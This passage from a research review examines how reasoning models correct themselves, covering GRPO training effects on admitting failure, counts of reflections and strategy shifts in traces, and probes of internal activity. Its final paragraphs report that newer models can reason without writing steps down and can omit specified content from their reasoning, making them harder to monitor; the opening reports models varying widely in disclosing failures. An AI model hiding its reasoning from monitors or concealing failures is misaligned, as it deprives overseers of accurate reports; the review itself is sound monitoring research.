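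Very small differences in training could change the outcome. In the most extreme of eight tests, Feng and colleagues continued training ten copies of one half-trained model, changing only the randomness in their later samples. The copies admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. In another experiment, they changed only how the computer grouped the calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, and the rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

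They argue that this behaviour can drift because the reward does not determine it. They tested the idea with the phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the training examples determined when to use the phrase, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When they taught the model to use it only after a particular marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

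GRPO can also directly discourage admissions of failure. An admission appears in a wrong response, so when some of the other responses in the group are right, the admission's tokens get a negative advantage like the rest of that response. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from this penalty raised disclosure by an average of 19 percentage points. In larger follow-ups, however, the exemption did not reliably reduce the variation between runs, so the penalty doesn't explain that variation.

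A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked better. Feng and colleagues applied it only to wrong answers in the correct format. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs fell from 19 percentage points to 9, but the model solved fewer problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9, and the share of problems solved rose by about 7 points. Applying the penalty only around the admission had no detectable effect. Applying it to the failed reasoning before the admission roughly halved the variation in the smaller model but lowered the share of problems solved by about 6 points.

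## What reasoning traces show about correction

Accuracy doesn't show how often a model corrects itself, so researchers have searched reasoning traces for corrections. The number they find depends heavily on what they count as a correction.

### Marking answers and changes of strategy

In the yogurt problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. Here is an invented trace: "He eats 60 yogurts. Each costs $1.50. Wait, $5 divided by 4 is $1.25. So he spends $75. Let me check: $2.50 a day for 30 days is $75."

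The simplest way to look for self-correction in a reasoning trace is to count words such as "wait". These words can accompany a real correction, but they can also appear when the model doubts a correct step. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes its own count of such phrases as a surface measure, useful for comparing conditions but not for counting real revisions.

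In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for answers instead. They had a language model read each trace line by line and list every line that answers the question or leaves only a trivial last step, such as adding two known numbers. A program then graded each candidate answer. Kang and colleagues call the text between consecutive candidates a reflection. The yogurt trace has two candidates, both $75, and one reflection, which confirms the first answer.

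d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, look for changes of strategy, or "shifts". A trace contains a shift if it has a phrase such as "wait" or "actually" and also makes a substantial change, such as rejecting an earlier idea or switching method. GPT-4o judged the traces and counted doubtful cases as no shift. The yogurt trace would probably count as having none, since the rules for the human annotators exclude small arithmetic fixes.

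Neither method would count the one real repair in this trace, from $1.50 to $1.25. Checks on the labels were also limited. Human annotators accepted 94% of the 426 candidate answers in a sample of Kang's traces, but they didn't look for candidates the model had missed. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, while pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time.

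### Reflections after the first answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

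The 2% figure makes repair look rarer than it is, because a trace can confirm the same answer many times. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per trace, and its accuracy rose from 92.2% for the first to 97.4% for the last. If one reflection repaired the answer in 5.2% of traces, those repairs would be less than 1% of all reflections. But only 7.8% of the first answers were wrong, so the reflections removed two-thirds of the errors.

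Marking errors may account for some of this. If the marking model marks an intermediate result as the first answer, the trace will seem to contain a wrong answer that was later corrected. In a second experiment, which partly checks for this, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. The last two columns of the table show the share of errors that the rest of the trace corrected, after subtracting any correct answers it made wrong.

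| Test | First answer, as marked | Reasoning stopped at first answer | Full trace | Errors removed, from marked answers | Errors removed, from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 2% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 9% | 17% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 17% | 30% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 27% | 14% |
| MATH | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 67% | 54% |

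The two estimates differ because different models did the marking and the stopping. The small detector may sometimes have stopped the reasoning before it reached an answer, which would exaggerate the benefit of continuing. But both estimates suggest that reflection removes at least half of the errors on MATH and a smaller share on the other tests.

Stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average. Kang and colleagues then added a model that takes only the question as input and sets the stopping point at either the first or the third candidate answer. This reduced the loss to 2.9 points and the saving to 24.5%. A more cautious setting saved 12% of the tokens and lost one point.

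Some reflection seems to be wasted. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked the word "wait" whenever a model gave it a low probability. This shortened the responses of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy. Models also sometimes confirm wrong answers. In one example from the paper, a model counts the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. It confirms 4,320 with "Yes, that's correct", but the right number is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440.

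The main limitation of Kang's method is that it doesn't count errors the model repairs before its first candidate answer. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before that answer and 3,700 after it, so the method leaves out three-quarters of the trace. For example, Llama 3.3 corrected a planted overtime rate from $15 to $12 before giving an answer, and Kang's method would treat that repair as part of a good first attempt.

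### What models learn from reflection

It is not obvious why training on traces full of reflections helps if those reflections mostly confirm answers. Kang and colleagues took correct traces that gave the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them off after the first through the sixth candidate answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Each set had 28 million tokens, so sets with longer traces covered fewer questions.

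Training on the longest traces from Qwen3-8B gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and later reflections for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, and reflections accounted for 1.15 of them, so the small contribution of reflection may partly depend on which model wrote the traces.

This experiment was unlikely to teach much repair, since the added reflections came from traces that repeated a right answer many times. Kang and colleagues therefore also varied the share of supervised training traces that contained a repair, from none to all. Raising that share did not make repair after an answer more common. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5% and 6% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, and final accuracy hardly changed.

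Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after training. The models' first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. The improvement therefore came mainly from better first answers, not from better correction afterward. Better self-correction could still explain it, because a model that learns to catch mistakes as it works will also give better first answers.

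### Changes of strategy and failure

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and tested copies saved throughout training. The tasks were MATH problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a board to free a car. Of more than a million traces, 6.31% contained a shift. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 2.57% of the traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.44% of those without.

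This comparison is misleading because it pools tasks of very different difficulty. Qwen almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift, but it changed strategy on those puzzles much more often than on the other tasks. Rush Hour therefore accounted for 83% of the traces with a shift and only 41% of the traces without one. Excluding Rush Hour, accuracy would be about 15% with a shift and 28% without.

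Problems within a task differ in difficulty, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also estimated the difference between attempts at the same problem. The table shows the versions of these estimates that adjust for sampling temperature.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift | Difference, in points | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
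| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

The crossword estimate is not statistically significant. On MATH, comparing attempts at the same problem cuts the difference by more than half, so much of the original difference arose because shifts happen more often on harder problems. The size of the remaining difference is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's separate estimates are between −0.3 and −1.1 points at the three lower temperatures and −6.2 at the highest, but its estimate for all four together is −8.3, which is hard to reconcile with the separate estimates.

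Even when attempts that change strategy succeed less often than other attempts at the same problem, the change may not be causing the failures. As with R1-Zero's reflections, it may happen mainly in attempts that are already going badly. Suppose half of the attempts at a problem start well, never change strategy and succeed 90% of the time. The other half start badly. A fifth of these change strategy and then succeed 30% of the time, while the rest always fail. Accuracy is then 30% among attempts that change strategy and 50% among those that don't, even though changing strategy raises the chance of success after a bad start from zero to 30%.

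Only about 0.4% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH traces contained both a shift and a right answer, so shifts could have raised its accuracy by at most about 0.4 points. That maximum assumes that every one of those traces would have failed without the shift.

It is less clear whether this applies to stronger reasoning models. The paper gives conflicting shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, with 0% to 0.25% in the main text and 4.70% to 5.17% in the table it cites. About 5% is probably right, because that table lists about 200 shifts in 4,000 traces at each temperature and another table gives an average of 4.96%. R1's accuracy without a shift was 54%, whereas a later version of R1 got 98% of the same problems right in Kang's tests. R1 may have had too little room for its usual reasoning, since the prompt told models to use at most 750 tokens and the later version used about 4,400.

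The token limit also matters for the finding that shifts did not become more common during training. The longest runs had 1,000 steps, with responses of at most 750 tokens. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, "wait" became common only after step 8,000, in much longer traces.

### Asking for a second attempt

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested what happens when a model has to reconsider. After each answer, they queried the model again and added the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The table shows the results on MATH, with the rates calculated from the number of answers that changed.

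| Model | First pass | Second pass | Correction rate, c | Corruption rate, γ | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% | 37% |

According to the paper's abstract, making a model reconsider when it is uncertain reliably improves accuracy. The results across all questions are less consistent. Llama lost 4.2 points, and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained only 0.45 points on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

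Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain on MATH is too large to come from resampling alone, which would leave accuracy unchanged on average. But the second pass gave the model more tokens as well as a request to reconsider. A compute-matched control could let the first attempt use as many tokens as both passes together, or use the same total for several independent answers and take a majority vote. This would show whether asking the model to reconsider is the best use of the tokens. Repeating the question with a neutral sentence in place of that request would show whether the wording matters.

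The second pass helped most when the model was uncertain, meaning that it spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1% on the most uncertain fifth of the MATH attempts, and from 35.9% to 41.8% on the rest. Most of this difference may arise because the uncertain group had a larger share of errors to correct. At the rates in the table, groups starting at 19.7% and 35.9% would gain about 14 and 7 points, close to the actual gains of 15 and 6.

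The paper's analysis of these attempts is consistent with this explanation. Uncertainty no longer predicts whether the second answer is right once the analysis controls for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. A smaller test with 500 problems and three other sentences did find a strong link. Either way, uncertainty could help a system decide which answers to send back, because uncertain answers are more often wrong.

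The second pass's success on Qwen is compatible with useful shifts in strategy being rare. The models seldom changed strategy on their own, and when they did, the attempt may already have been going wrong. The second pass made them reconsider every answer, including wrong ones they would otherwise have left unchanged. It could also help without changing the strategy, for example if the model used the same method and avoided a mistake. Similarly, in Tsui's test with planted errors, adding "Wait" prompted many corrections that models had not started on their own.

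### Backtracking in longer traces

Backtracking is common in longer traces and under a looser definition. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces, typically 7,000 to 9,000 words long, that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored how strongly each line backtracks. On the 2024 problems, at least 93% of the traces with right answers had a moderate backtrack, as did nearly all of those with wrong answers.

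The timing of backtracks differed more. In traces with right answers, the first moderate backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words, compared with 3,000 in traces with wrong answers. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4% to 5% of the lines backtracked if the answer was right and 21% to 25% if it was wrong. Backtracks in wrong traces were also more often clustered. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs often accompany right answers, while late, repeated ones suggest that the model is stuck. Since they pool traces from different problems, some of this contrast may again reflect how hard the problems were.

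One example shows why the final answer is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. The model had to find the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². It wrote −16 where it needed −17, reached an equation with no solution, cited a theorem that guarantees one, and concluded that it had made a mistake. Its final answer, 134, satisfies the divisibility condition, so it had apparently recovered from the error. The answer still counts as wrong because 110 also satisfies the condition and is smaller.

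Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reach a more negative conclusion about later attempts. They compared the first full solution with later ones in traces from five open models of up to 70 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME and GPQA, the later solutions corrected only about 1% to 8% of wrong first ones, as calculated from the paper's results. For Qwen3-8B on the AIME, right-to-wrong changes were nearly three times as common as wrong-to-right ones.

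Kang and colleagues, however, found that the same model's accuracy on the same test rose from 67.9% to 70.8% between its first and final answers. One likely reason for the difference is that a model doesn't always submit its later solution. If it tries a second method, gets a wrong result and returns to its correct first answer, Jiang's comparison can count this as a change from right to wrong, while Kang's counts no change.

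Jiang and colleagues also inserted messages telling Qwen3-8B that there was an error early in its reasoning. While the model was still working on its first solution, it corrected the error 67% of the time. In another 32% of cases, it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. In later solutions, it made these false corrections 64% of the time and left the error alone 31% of the time. Counting apologies and revised lines would therefore greatly overstate how often the model corrected its errors.

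### What the text leaves out

A model's internal activity may also contain information about an error that its trace doesn't show. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether a trace would end in a right answer. The probe ranked a right trace above a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the confidence that models stated in words and 50% for guessing. After the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text, the probe already reached 79%.

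Such an early prediction may partly reflect the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines this with models that pass their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe ranked correct responses above incorrect ones 76% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that read the question and the words so far. The probe also kept some of its predictive ability when comparing two answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

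Researchers may be able to read a signal of correctness in a model's internal activity even if the model doesn't use it. When Yuan copied internal activity from correct traces into incorrect ones, the output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero, but the intervention was crude, so its failure proves little. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It reports that pushing a model's activity in a direction associated with correctness did not consistently improve its reasoning, even when the researchers had optimised that direction to produce correct answers.

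In other experiments, the activity did contain useful information. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying the activity at single tokens of a reasoning trace into a new attempt that answered without reasoning. This often produced the right answer to a GSM8K problem, even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one. A practical system would still need a way to choose which token to copy from. Like the results from Tsui's planted errors, these results suggest that some self-correction failures happen because the model doesn't use information it already has.

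Models can reverse an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks which multiple-choice option a model favours at each step as it reasons only through its internal activity. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option and then switched to another, and it was more accurate in those cases than in the rest. About half of the switches ended at the right answer. The model usually abandoned the option worded most like the question, so it often seems to have rejected a superficial match.

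This matters more as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

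OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to the ability to reason without writing the steps down, and reports that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. A newer model whose traces contain fewer corrections than an older model's may be making fewer errors, missing more of them, or correcting them without writing the corrections down.
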